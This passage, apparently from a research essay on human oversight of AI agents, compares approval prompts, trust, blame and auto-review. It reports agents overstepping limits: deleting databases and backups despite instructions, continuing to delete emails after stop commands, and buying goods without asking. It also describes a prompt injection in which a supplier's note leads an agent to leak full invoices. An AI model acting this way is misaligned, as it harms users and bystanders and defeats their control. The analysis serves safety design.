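| Insufficient control: the user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 | Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database after an instruction to change nothing |
| No timely intervention: the problem is visible, but too late to prevent it | 60 | 54 | A coding agent in Cursor deleted a database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person doesn't restore control | 42 | 17 | An OpenClaw agent went on deleting emails after repeated commands to stop |
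| No effective repair: the user can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent erased a whole drive partition, bypassing the recycle bin |

The third column matters because the taxonomy defines agents broadly. In 65% of all incidents, the user took part in every step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. Most of the handoff failures were of this kind, such as a companion chatbot that kept making sexual advances after users objected. Only 17 involved an agent working by itself, which is closest to how a browser agent works.

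The inbox in the OpenClaw case belonged to a director of AI alignment at Meta. Commands from a phone had no effect, and more than 200 emails were gone by the time the director got to a computer and shut down the program. The taxonomy's finding that people generally regained control from outside the interface is based on three cited cases, including this one, and the taxonomy doesn't count how often this happened. The case still shows a weakness of typed commands, which the model has to interpret like any other message. A stop button that halts the surrounding program doesn't depend on the model.

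In another incident, a journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking. The journalist therefore had no confirmation request to review.

These records can't show whether handoffs reduce errors overall. News reports don't cover cases where a user spots a wrong date and cancels, and the records don't indicate whether the agent was supposed to ask the user at any point.

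### Trust after failures and false alarms

Driving researchers have measured trust by asking drivers and watching what they do. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people use a simulated Level 3 car, which let them watch videos on a tablet. On the last of three drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the others.

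Drivers rated their trust eight times during each drive, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings fell as soon as the car failed, then recovered fully. Their behaviour changed faster than their ratings. They monitored the car more when the failure began and less as soon as it ended. An early failure reduced trust no more than a late one.

It isn't clear that the drivers' trust should have fully recovered. The car had left its lane twice in about 15 minutes, and they had no information about its limits. Someone who catches a browser agent booking the wrong date may likewise check the next few bookings and then stop, even if the agent is no better with dates than before.

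Ebinger and colleagues varied when the car failed, not when it asked the driver to take over, so their result provides little evidence about requests that come too early or too late. Some evidence on unnecessary requests comes from earlier research, cited in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023), in which both false alarms and missed warnings reduced trust in automated systems.

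Drivers' reported trust can differ from their behavior. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes an experiment in which a voice or character in the car gave drivers information that was correct either always or 67% of the time. Accuracy did not change the trust drivers reported in questionnaires, but when they had to ask for the information, they obeyed fewer takeover requests from the less accurate system.

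When the system told people what was happening and why without being asked, its accuracy made no difference to how often they obeyed it. An explanation can therefore keep people cooperating with a system that is often wrong. Handoff messages carry the same risk, because a browser agent that has misread a page can still give a clear and convincing reason for a payment.

There is little direct evidence that frequent requests reduce trust in software agents. In Hamid and colleagues' questionnaire, passengers trusted a talkative car's decisions about when to speak as much as a selective car's.

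### Does frequent asking protect users?

The case for frequent handoffs is that people can't reject actions they never see, and they may know things the agent doesn't, such as that they already have travel insurance. The case against is that constant requests train people to approve by habit, so handoffs stop protecting them but still make them look responsible for the agent's actions.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three designs in a study of 113 people who didn't work in software. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as trying to buy a $25 airport lounge pass or read the user's bank transactions.

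One group approved or rejected every action. In the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Asked about everything | Model screened first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
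| Out-of-scope actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Out-of-scope actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |

The people who had to answer the most requests blocked the most out-of-scope actions, the opposite of what we would expect from approval fatigue. But 18 requests in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to cause fatigue, and Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more requests. The seven out-of-scope actions may also have kept people alert, since a good agent would presumably overstep much less often.

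Yan's results also show that fewer requests don't automatically lead to more careful answers. The group with its own rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions it was asked about. That 67% is somewhat inflated because people who had chosen "never" weren't asked and so couldn't say no. The 60% in the last row includes them and is a fairer comparison. However, Yan added some participants to the rules group later without random assignment, and the difference between the rules group and the group with a screening model was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

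Approving an out-of-scope action wasn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, a step many travellers would welcome.

In a questionnaire afterwards, people said they felt about equally in control with all three designs, even though 50% more out-of-scope actions went ahead in the rules group than in the group that was asked about every action. A company that relied on the questionnaire would have missed this difference.

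### Who takes the blame

In Yan's rules group, 148 out-of-scope actions went ahead, and the user had approved 133 (90%) of them. Anyone who later read the log would find the user's consent to those 133 actions, although the assistant had proposed all 148.

Tang and colleagues argue that unless someone assigns responsibility in advance, it falls on users, who are the least able to manage the risk. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* places part of the responsibility on whoever configured the agent, because that person or company decided what the user could see, stop or undo. Neither work tested how banks, courts or the public would divide the blame, but Google already tells users of auto browse that they are responsible for its mistakes.

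Removing the handoff wouldn't necessarily help the user, who might bear the same loss without a chance to prevent it. It would be fairer to judge the approval by what the request showed. The traveller could reasonably have caught the error if the request showed "Saturday 7 June" next to an instruction to book for Friday, but the approval shows very little if the request only read "Shall I continue?"

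Judging approvals this way requires a record of both the request and the user's click. Tang and colleagues suggest that confirmations should also show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which manipulative features it noticed. The record could then help a user who approved a purchase but had no way of knowing about a hidden subscription.

### Fewer requests

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial agents often make users choose between approving many actions themselves and leaving the decisions to an automated reviewer they can hardly control. A sandbox can also reduce permission requests by letting the agent work freely where it can't reach anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%, but warns that a sandbox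 protects users only if someone has configured it correctly.

Sandboxing works less well for a browser agent, because purchases and emails take effect outside the sandbox. An automatic check on each action is easier to adapt to browser agents. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats under its automated review are interrupted at least once. When the check blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue. Auto mode in Claude Code works similarly, but returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams.

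Cursor's figure shows that people are interrupted less often, but it doesn't show whether they make fewer mistakes. Anthropic offers some evidence on mistakes. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

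### More informative requests

An approval request can look harmless if the problem lies in an earlier step. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Text in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the full invoices into a file, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a user who reads every word of the request may still approve it.

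*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty people each made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
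| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

For the invoices, the last version quoted the user's restriction and stated that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoices. This information came from a record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account.

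Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts better may have helped further. The estimated difference between the last two versions was about 8 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 20-point improvement to a slight worsening. People also rated the two longer versions as much more demanding on a workload questionnaire.

If every request is detailed, the extra reading and the wrongly rejected actions add up. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, of which ten are unsafe. At the rates in the table, replacing the short description with the linked evidence would stop about three more unsafe actions, but the user would also reject about 60 more safe ones and spend nearly five more hours reading. If an automatic check narrowed the 1,000 requests to 50 that included the ten unsafe ones, the extra reading would take about 14 minutes. Sending fewer,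 more informative requests therefore works best, provided the check rarely misses an unsafe action and the user doesn't start answering the 50 detailed requests out of habit.

A developer can also have the agent ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people engage with plans. But the plan for the invoice task would have looked fine, because the agent read the misleading note only after it started work.

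### Reversible actions

If an action is easy to undo, a careless approval does less harm. An agent can move files to the bin instead of erasing them, save an email as a draft, or choose a hotel room with free cancellation. Some practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed already worked this way, and one relied on backups in case an agent made a mistake.

Some actions can't be undone because they affect other people. In one incident in the taxonomy, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. The user asked the agent to reverse this, but it couldn't restore the member's place. The member had never used the agent and had no chance to approve or reject the removal.

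Even when an action is reversible, the user has to notice the mistake in time to undo it. Free cancellation until Thursday doesn't help a traveller who approved the wrong date without reading it and finds out on Friday.
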